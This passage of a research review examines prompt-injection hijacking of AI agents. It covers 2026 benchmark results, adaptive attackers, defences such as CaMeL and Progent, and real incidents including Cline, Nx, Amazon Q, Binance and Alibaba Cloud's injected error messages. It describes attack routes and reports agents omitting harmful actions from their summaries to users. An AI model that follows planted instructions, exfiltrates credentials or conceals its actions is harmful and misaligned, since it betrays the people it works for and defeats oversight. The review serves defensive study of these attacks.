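Other tests from 2026 also limit how common botched attacks could have been. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get agents to use their owners' resources for an outsider, for instance by running the outsider's computing job or posting from an official account. Their attacks succeeded between 70% and 90% of the time on four models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The remaining 10% to 30% or so includes every kind of failure, so botched attacks were at most that common. Many of the attacks were open requests from an outsider,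 so the hijack rates may not apply to hidden instructions, but there is less reason to think that agents would be worse at carrying out hidden instructions.

A capable agent can fill gaps in an attacker's instructions. *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious users, so it concerns misuse rather than hijacking. For 44 known flaws in web applications, it compared an agent that had received the attacker's instructions with a script that made the same calls directly. For every attack that the script completed, the agent succeeded in at least one attempt. In one case it succeeded because it supplied steps that the attacker had left out. A capable hijacked agent may do the same, so an attacker who forgets a step may no longer have to send new instructions.

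Nöther and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to carry out harmful actions. Their main attacker, however, was a corrupted agent working alongside the others, which was more effective than planted text. The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when Sun and Zhang, in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm and counted how often they reached an unsafe outcome. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 72% at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. No model refused anything, so every run that didn't reach an unsafe outcome was a failed attempt. These results seem to show clearly that a more capable agent does more damage.

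The rise, though, comes from the tasks that don't involve hijacking. The 36 tasks mix three kinds of danger: innocent requests that are unsafe in the circumstances (such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth), harmful requests from the user, and indirect injection. Only the first two account for the rise. As reasoning effort increased, the rate for harmful requests went from 50% to 100%, while injection attacks succeeded in 10, 9 and 10 of 11 tasks. The injection attacks often required only simple actions, such as changing one number in the robot's configuration file. GPT-6 Astra could do nearly all of them at its lowest setting, so extra reasoning had little left to improve. Eleven tasks are also too few to reliably detect a real difference of several percentage points.

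Some broader comparisons find no such link. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, models that scored higher on graduate-level science questions were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be chance. *INFUSE* (2026) reports attack success rates of 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. These findings are compatible with the others because a developer can make a model better at its work while also training it to resist injections, and the two changes push the success rate in opposite directions.

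Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, shows one way to separate being hijacked from finishing the attack. He attacked agents during web tasks of 4 to 12 actions and, for one set of attacks, also reported results for only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed the task in 28 runs and carried out none of the attacks. This rules out the simplest explanation for their low scores, that they were incompetent at the web tasks, though it doesn't prove they could have achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-4o could not complete any of the multi-step tasks. One attack meant to make it stop working was counted as a success, but it would have failed that task anyway. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were far less safe as coding agents, where similar hand-written attacks reached success rates of up to 100% and 79%, respectively.

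### Longer goals

Nearly all the completed attacks in these tests were short. The simple model predicts that agents' incompetence will protect longest against goals that take many steps, and real attackers have been moving towards such goals. Brodt and colleagues arranged known incidents and demonstrations by date and found that the early ones passed through two or three of the seven attack stages they define, while some later ones passed through five.

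Several tests from 2026 describe their attacks as long-horizon, but the term covers different things. In *AgentLAB* (2026), one model plans the attack, a second carries it out and revises it in response to what the agent does, and a third judges whether it worked. One of its attack types takes the goals of AgentDojo, an older test with simulated banking, chat and travel tools, and spreads each injection over the user's inbox, calendar and files. According to *ROPE* (2026), which describes a defence tested on these cases, the harmless-looking material in between keeps any single piece from standing out. Spreading out the injection lengthens the persuasion but doesn't necessarily give the agent more work to do once it is persuaded, so such a test mainly measures hijacking.

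*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) comes closer to testing completion. It builds its attacks around a recording of the target agent doing the user's task normally, and gives each attack a fixed end state and a planned route of several steps from the injection to that state. The goals include changing who can access something and planting material that will influence the agent later. The targets are two widely used coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5.

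A long attack could also fail because it gives the agent more chances to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance at each step of recognising the attack and stopping. A ten-step attack would then go undetected only 35% of the time. But *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of harm from ordinary-looking user requests, found that agents' safety behaviour mostly appears in the first few steps and rarely returns. If the agent can recognise the attack only during the first three steps, the same attack goes undetected 73% of the time, and adding more steps doesn't make detection any likelier. The agent's own mistakes would then be the main obstacle to a long attack, and each new model makes fewer of them.

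A direct test would keep the agent and the injection the same and vary only the number of steps the goal requires. A good start would be to rerun the thefts that scored zero in 2025 with a current agent and a limit of fifty steps instead of ten.

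## Experiments on resistance to hijacking, by training and by system design

In the comparison of fifty attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped half by recognising the injection. If other new models do the same, designed protection may have started working just as models became competent enough to carry out the attacks. But those injections were fixed texts written before the model existed. Models resisted less well in tests with more determined attackers, and in some of those tests the best protection came from software outside the model.

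### A public competition against 13 models

In a three-week competition on the website of the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, built 41 scenarios with help from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In each one, an agent was partway through a job, and the participant controlled one piece of text that it was about to read. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. About 13% of submitted attacks succeeded.

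Incompetence explains little of the difference between models, because each harmful action was close to what the agent was already doing and had to be achievable in one turn, such as opening a garage door with a single command. Dziemian and colleagues found that general capability correlated only weakly with resistance across all 13 models, and they conclude that a model's family and training matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, both scored around 85% on graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more resistant, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

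The agents took harmful actions more often than these rates suggest, because most scenarios also required them to hide the action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts and left it out of its closing message in about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 left it out in only 24% of cases, so its 0.5% rate implies harmful actions in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to a firm that never reads its agent's summaries. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and few real attackers would have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack.

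They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. Good attacks on resistant models were rare, but an attacker who had one could use it repeatedly. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker with the resources to beat the hardest target could beat most of the others with little extra effort. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

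### Newer models that were easier to hijack

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, tests agents that work at a command line. It combines 40 long jobs, such as debugging or deploying software, with 56 attack scenarios, for about 26,000 undefended runs on 19 models. Each run gets two scores. The first uses a model to classify whether the injection influenced the agent's actions, which is close to a hijack rate, and it averaged 19.6%. The second uses fixed rules to detect concrete traces, such as a stolen file or an altered password, and it averaged 15.4%.

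The gap between the two scores was widest for the weakest models. The judge found that injections had influenced GPT-3.5-Turbo in 16.8% of runs, but only 7.5% of runs left traces of a successful attack. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 29.9% and 16.2%. For GPT-5, they were 26.3% and 25.8%, so almost every hijacking seems to have succeeded. These pairs can't give exact completion rates, because the judge missed some hijackings. For GPT-5.4, for example, the rules detected traces of success in 19.6% of runs, while the judge flagged influence in only 12.6%. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the tests in which newer agents stopped botching attacks.

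Resistance improved less steadily. By both scores, the tiny GPT-5-Nano was the safest of the three GPT-5 models and GPT-5 the least safe. The later GPT-5.4's rate was half of GPT-5's by the judge's score, but only a quarter lower by the trace score. GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions as if they were a legitimate step towards the user's goal, and it finished the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user whose job was finished would have had little reason to look for a problem. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs.

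Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have done best, with a rate of 3.2% according to the judge. But a spending limit cut many of its runs short, so that number shouldn't count as evidence of resistance. The limit protected the agent by accident, as incompetence used to, and a user with a bigger budget would lose that protection.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Of 456 attacks that had worked in the test's own simple set-up, 22% worked again when replayed in the coding products Claude Code and Codex CLI. Some of the drop must come from selection, since an attack that has succeeded once will not succeed every time. But reruns in the Gray Swan competition worked about half the time or more on the models that were hardest to attack, so the change of software probably lowered the success rate too.

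### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for coding, computer use and browser use. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and professional attackers had ten at each browser scenario. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. All the models could reason at length before acting.

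| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browser (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23, then 15 | 7, then 8 | 81, then 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8, then 11 | 4, then 3 | 71, then 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7, then 5 | 4, then 4 | 9, then 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 11, then 0 |

For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that inspect what the agent is about to read and flag anything resembling a planted instruction. They helped Opus 5 in coding but did little for computer use. The small increases in two cells are probably due to chance. The browser tests used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It stopped almost all attacks, even on Mythos 5, which attackers had hijacked in more than half of the scenarios without safeguards. Mythos 5 was more capable than Sonnet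 5 but far easier to hijack in a browser, and nearly all its safety there came from the external safeguards.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, although the true share of breakable scenarios could still be about 2%. Both parts of auto mode depend on recognising an attack, so a text or an action that looks innocent enough could get past them. In the coding tests, Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so the success rate of 0.56% per attempt against Opus 5 doesn't show how often an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself would succeed.

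Comparisons with older results suggest progress in computer use but not in coding. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Opus 4.6. In computer use without safeguards, attackers had succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The second figure equals 11 of 14 scenarios, so if the scenarios were the same, the number that attackers could break fell from 11 with Opus 4.6 to 7 with Opus 4.8 and 1 with Opus 5. In coding, Opus 4.6 had withstood all 200 attempts, while the later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 scenarios. Either the newer model was less resistant or the test had become harder. A harder test is quite likely, since Gray Swan keeps improving its attacker, and in that case the perfect score held only until the attacker improved.

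To compare Opus 5 with other developers' models, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. They cover 28 scenarios involving harm that is hard to undo, such as destroying data or sending money. The attacks had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, which is the figure Schneier quoted. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. Two or three successful attacks out of the 1,130 would be enough to produce the figures for Opus 5. The attacks were also older than the model, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. Anthropic ran the tests on its competitors' models itself, so an independent repeat would be useful.

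None of these results can safely be applied to the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models released in November are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that earlier versions were paired the same way. Fable 5.2 is therefore a successor to Mythos 5, and nobody could have guessed Mythos 5's weakness in the browser from its coding results. Opus 5's scores are even weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which come from companies with their own training methods.

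### Attackers who revise their attempts

The largest test with an adaptive attacker is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two American universities and Perplexity, which runs its own browser agent. The team collected over 32,000 injections from web pages that a deployed agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They sampled 1,024 tasks, most built on these real injections, and tried each on seven agents. When an injection failed, one model analyzed the failure and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the attacker achieved its goal. The last two columns separate goals that only affect the agent's answer from goals that change something, such as a file or a message.

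| Agent | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Goals affecting the answer | Goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
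| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Resistance to the original injections (first column) was a poor guide to resistance after revision (second column). GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked equally safe against the original injections, and both looked safer than Sonnet 5. After revision, Sonnet 5 was by far the safest of the three, and Kimi K2 had almost no protection left.

Revising attacks on GPT-5.5 also worked better than repeating them would have. If each attempt had kept its original 0.5% chance of success, 64 independent attempts would have achieved the goal in about 27% of tasks, but the attacker achieved it in 65%. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5, retrying had succeeded less often than this formula predicts because some tasks were harder than others. Against GPT-5.5, the attacker learned enough from its failures to more than make up for that. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in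 31% of tasks, below the formula's 73%, so many of the tasks must have been close to immune.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did much better against goals that change something, which are the closest to the fraud at the building firm, than against the rest. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, both released in 2025, achieved about 90% of the same goals, so a newer and more capable agent could surely have achieved most of them too. The attackers' low success rates are therefore good evidence that some models have been trained to resist and aren't just failing to finish, and that this resistance is strongest where an attack would do something rather than say something. But an attacker with 64 attempts still succeeded in more than a quarter of these tasks against GPT-5.5.

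*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in a smaller test. Within ten attempts, the adaptive attack succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4% and 0% for a fixed attack.

Models can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues showed models each page twice, once asking whether it contained an injection and once as part of a job. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged the same injection when asked.

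This is an argument for a separate detector that checks each page before the agent reads it. Such detectors are prone to false alarms because ordinary web pages are full of instructions ("click here", "enter your password"). GPT-6 Astra was the best general model at this task, but it flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that was more accurate and much cheaper to run, and it flagged only 1.35% of harmless pages when it read their underlying code. Even that rate may be too high, because if one page in 10,000 contained an injection, the detector would raise about 135 false alarms for each real one, and users would soon start ignoring them.

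### A vulnerability that came from the test software

Tests can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* traces the spurious 62.8% attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B to two main faults in the test software. Of 43 injections, 39 never reached the agent, which saw some default text instead. The software also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. An agent that correctly looked something up in a database could therefore count as hijacked. In a set of 258 recorded runs, this second fault alone raised the measured success rate from 1.2% to 21.7%.

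With both faults corrected, Llama 3.1 8B read the injection in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. The model could use the tools and completed 92% of ordinary tasks, so incompetence does not explain the result. But the result does not show that the model is safe, because the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had revised, and a model that resists those can still fail against stronger ones. Only one of the same 43 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but in Anthropic's tests, stronger attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time.

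Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, could not operate the tools at all. *Silent Failures* classes its resistance as unmeasurable. This is the right way to treat any agent that could not have carried out the attack, because scoring it as secure would mistake inability for resistance.

### Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

All the protection described so far relies on a model, or a classifier, recognising an attack. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recall what happened to 12 published defences of this kind. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, and adaptive attackers then broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The alternative is to assume that the agent will sometimes be hijacked and to limit what it can do. (Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that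 builds tools on this principle, so they have a commercial interest in it.)

The simplest limit is on the agent's permissions. If the building firm let its agent enter invoices but not edit suppliers' records, the fraudster's instruction would fail however skilfully the agent tried to carry it out. Permissions are easy to set when an agent has one fixed job, but harder when the user's requests keep changing, because somebody has to decide each time what the agent may do.

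Progent, a system published in 2025, gives that decision to a language model. The model writes rules for each task, stating which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and an ordinary program checks every action against them. In its developers' tests, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack to trick the rule-writing model into allowing too much, which succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. This was a weak test of the defence, because the changes meant to fool Progent had probably also made the text less persuasive to the agent.

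The cost was high. Progent reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Work | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | User tasks completed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
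| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

In banking, the protection did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. With email and calendars, it halved that number, although the attacks had never worked even without the protection. The same small model did the tasks and wrote the rules, and a larger model would probably write better rules. The experiment used only eight user tasks of each kind. Still, the table suggests that a firm should measure how such a defence affects its own tasks before deciding that the loss is too great.

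CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails or web pages, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of data, such as the amount on an invoice. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks before every action whether data from that source may be used that way. At the building firm, the program would read each email, extract any invoice and enter it. The fraudster's instruction could reach the second model, but that model cannot add a step that changes a bank account.

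According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The agent with CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended one. The seven-point drop in task completion is modest, but the tests used OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than the one in the Progent experiment, so the two defenses' results can't be compared directly.

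CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it doesn't check whether a stranger's text is true. A fraudster who sends a false invoice could still get it entered, because the bookkeeper asked the agent to enter invoices. An injection could also distort the summary the bookkeeper reads. CaMeL's developers didn't aim to prevent such text-only harms, though Chen and colleagues' attacks on what agents told their users succeeded in 81% of tasks against GPT-5.5. The developers also showed that small amounts of private data could leak indirectly, such as through a program's errors. Some requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", can't be planned before the agent has read the email.

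For those cases, most designs fall back on asking the user. In the main test by Liao and colleagues, attacks on Operator succeeded 7.6% of the time with its confirmation checks and 30.9% without them. The lower figure depends on the user rejecting dangerous requests. If the user approved half of them without reading, the rate would rise to about 19%, and people who see many harmless requests tend to start approving them unread. Asking less often would help, but then the software must identify which actions are dangerous, and an attacker can try to use actions it won't flag.

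### Protection against a fully competent agent

If an agent never made mistakes, every hijacking would achieve the attacker's goal unless a safeguard stopped it. Limits on permissions and CaMeL's fixed plan would still block the same actions, because neither relies on the agent failing. Resistance from training would also remain, but safety would depend on it much more, because without other safeguards the attack success rate would rise to equal the hijack rate.

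Asking users to confirm actions would probably protect them less as agents became more competent. A hijacked agent of early 2025 might have asked for permission at an odd moment or for something obviously unrelated to the job. A more competent one could do nearly all the legitimate work first and then present the harmful step as a routine part of it, much as GPT-5 treated planted instructions as part of the user's job. The bookkeeper would be approving one line in a long list, and her best protection would be a check that bypasses the agent, such as phoning the supplier.

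Even under strict permissions, a competent agent can still do whatever its ordinary work requires. An agent that can enter invoices but not change account numbers could enter a false invoice that matches a real order in date, amount and wording. Narisetty and colleagues name attacks that use only permitted actions as the next thing to test. The weak agent in their experiment would have been a poor subject for that test, because combining harmless-looking actions into a fraud takes planning. Current agents plan much better, so the value of a permission limit now depends on how much damage a capable hijacked agent could do within it.

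## Hijacked agents in deployed systems

Since July 2025, attackers have turned, or tried to turn, several widely used agents against the people running them. Few cases are well documented, and in nearly all of those the attacker combined the agent with ordinary hacking, so working out how much the agent had to do with the harm, or the lack of it, takes care.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for code editors. In July 2025, an intruder added a prompt to the extension, instructing the assistant to delete the user's local files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

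The intruder got in through an ordinary security lapse. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token used in building the extension had broader permissions than it should have. The intruder used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included that code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and puts the extension's installations at more than 964,000. That figure is cumulative, so the number of people who installed the tampered version before AWS withdrew it may be far smaller.

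The planted code had a syntax error that kept it from running, and AWS concluded that it had changed nothing on customers' systems. Of the four reasons an attack can do no harm, the one that applied here was the attacker's own mistake. However, Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, reports that the intruder wanted to warn users about the product's weaknesses, so the error may have been deliberate.

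The assistant never received the prompt, so the case is no evidence about its competence or resistance. Deleting files is a short task, though, and the agents Liao and colleagues tested in 2025 were already good at similar tasks. If the code had run and the assistant had obeyed, it could probably have done serious damage.

### Nx, August 2025

On 26 August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. These stayed available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025). They searched each victim's computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They also looked for AI agents already installed there, such as Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q, and prompted these agents to help with the search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted tools already on a victim's machine.

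The malware was already running on the computer and could call the agent directly, as if it were the user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. But the agents were still being asked to work for an attacker, and the case provides a count of failures, which is very rare. The malware uploaded what it found to public repositories, where investigators could examine it. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* counted 366 systems on which the malware had targeted AI tools. The tool wrote the list of files that the attackers had asked for on only 95 of them, or 26%.

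Other reports are less precise. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the AI step succeeded in "hundreds of cases", so Wiz may have examined more systems or counted success differently. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the AI part of the attack often didn't work, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Results also depended on whether the computer had Claude or Gemini.

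At least two of the four reasons could explain the other 271 systems. GitGuardian believes that many agents refused, and some replied that they would not run what looked like a search for credentials. Such refusals would be a designed protection against malicious users, which helped here because the malware was posing as the user. Some agents may also have tried and failed, or the prompt may have been poor. Nobody has published a breakdown separating these explanations, so the 26% is closest to an attack success rate for one small task, rather than a hijack rate or a completion rate.

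The refusals did little to limit the damage. Because the malware also stole credentials without any help from an agent, the leaks that followed would probably have happened even if every agent had refused. Attackers used at least 480 compromised accounts to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, including over 700 from one organisation, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories containing them.

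### Cline, February 2026

The clearest case of a real hijacking involves a Claude-based agent that the developers of Cline, a coding agent, used to sort bug reports on GitHub. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report, and the sorting agent followed them, according to an account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

Sorting bug reports sounds like a job with little power to do harm. But the sorting job shared stored files with the job that released new versions of Cline, as Willison (2026) explains, and through those files the attacker could reach the key for publishing a release. On 17 February, the attacker used the key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a third agent, on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. (Some of these may have been automated, so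 4,000 is not necessarily the number of people or machines affected.)

This attack passed every stage of the simple model. The agent read the text, adopted the attacker's goal and carried it out, and nobody stopped the attack before the tampered version reached users. The harm was small only because the attacker did so little with the access. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source program and that the release contained no malicious code. None of the four reasons fits exactly, but lack of motive comes closest, since whoever held the key had no apparent wish to do anything worse. With the same key, the Nx attackers could have sent their malware to the same users.

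The security researcher Adnan Khan told Cline about the flaw on 1 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, and the attacker found Khan's proof of concept and used it before Khan meant to publish it. Khan had tested it only on a copy of Cline's repository, according to a statement collected by the AI Incident Database. Cline fixed the flaw on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan going public, but the fix didn't cancel the publishing key, which the attacker used eight days later.

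Within 47 days of a researcher privately reporting a flaw in an agent, someone else had used it to tamper with a product that thousands of people downloaded. A better model might have resisted the instructions in the title, but a sorting agent that could not run commands or affect a release would have been safe even if it had followed them.

### Demonstrations and criminal tools, summer 2026

Khan's work was a demonstration until someone else used it in an attack. Most demonstrations are never used that way, so counting them together with attacks would make hijacking look more common than it is.

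*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, at the firm Manifold Security, showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, rising to critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The flaw was in the ordinary code of Claude for Chrome, which did not check that a real user had started the task. An attacker did not need to persuade the model of anything, so training it to resist planted text would not have helped.

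Research like this is good evidence of what attackers could do, but not of how often they do it, because researchers choose their targets, take as long as they need and rarely publish failed attacks. Four demonstrations in ten days may just mean that more people have started looking for these attacks.

Evidence about criminals is more informative, even when it is thin. In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that cybercriminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. This weakens the argument that agents are safe because nobody has a motive to attack them. Tools also spread the cost of an attack across their users, so each attack can be profitable at a lower success rate. But a tool in development may never work reliably. If criminals kept paying for one, that would be much stronger evidence that it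 worked, since they would be unlikely to keep buying a tool that earned them nothing.

### Binance, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools along the way, but the published details do not support calling the theft the first catastrophe caused by a hijacked agent.

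AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which reports Binance's initial findings (the headline is in Singapore dollars), traces the attack to June. An engineer on the team that looked after Binance's wallets, the systems that store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a program that hackers had tampered with. The engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, according to the CNBC account quoted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer.

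Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that on 20 October the attacker reached the AI tool through the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise two more machines. One belonged to the wallet engineer from June and held a token for deploying software. The other belonged to a third engineer. Nine days later, the attacker logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script, and began emptying the wallets. The first transfers took four minutes. The last came nearly four hours after the attack began, while Binance was still trying to revoke the attacker's authorisations. Binance eventually froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

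The tool's role was therefore to get the attacker from one engineer's computer to two others. That step mattered a great deal because the theft used both those computers. But intruders have moved between computers on the same network for decades, and this attacker might have found another route.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a similar view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He lists the other steps, including the tampered program, the fake recruiter and the overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "none of it required a model". He considers the role of the victim's own AI tool new. He calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

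It is less certain whether the tool was hijacked, in the sense of an agent taking up an attacker's goal. Binance's report, as Muncaster quotes it, refers to "compromised internal AI tooling". The attacker may have planted instructions that the tool followed, or exploited a flaw in the software around the model. The attacker may also have used the second engineer's access to give the tool orders, which would be misuse of a stolen account. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which would be a sensible response to any of these. Until the cause is known, the $6.3 billion should not be counted among losses from prompt injection.

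### Alibaba Cloud, December 2026

In the most recent case, which did not involve criminals, a developer in China found in early December 2026 that ordinary requests to Alibaba Cloud, made through its official command-line tool, were returning errors that contained instructions for AI agents. The agents were to report the user's login name, email and internet address, the location of the project's code, and their own task, instructions and tools, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

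Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the prompts, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop using prompts for this purpose. It said the user's agent had been making requests at a high rate, but the developer also got the same response with a single request. One other person tried to reproduce the response and could not.

The developer handed over no data, and there is no evidence that anyone's agent did. That lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because an agent that complied would have sent the data during a routine job and its user might never have found out. Only Alibaba Cloud is likely to know how many agents complied, and it has not said whether it received any data. None of the four reasons can be assigned to this case, because harm may have occurred.

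Keeping the agent away from suspicious websites would not have blocked these instructions, because they came from a service that the user was paying for and that the agent had to contact to do its job.

### Injections on the public web

Individual cases don't show how many injections agents encounter. The best evidence is a collection of over 32,000 injections that Chen and colleagues took from pages a deployed agent had read over a year. This collection is more useful than a search of the whole web because it leaves out pages that no agent visits. However, it reflects the habits of one company's users and includes only injections that a person or detector recognised.

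Most real injections seem to have been fairly mild. The success rates that Chen and colleagues reported for different goals imply that in about 70% of their test tasks, the attacker wanted only to affect the agent's answer. The share among real injections may differ somewhat, since some tasks didn't use a real one. Changing only the answer can still do harm, as when a page gets an agent to recommend a fraudulent shop and the user could lose money.

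The injections also seldom worked as originally written, succeeding at most 4% of the time against any of the seven agents. They succeeded much more often after automated revision, which suggests that the people planting text on the web in 2026 had not tried very hard and could have gotten far more out of agents.

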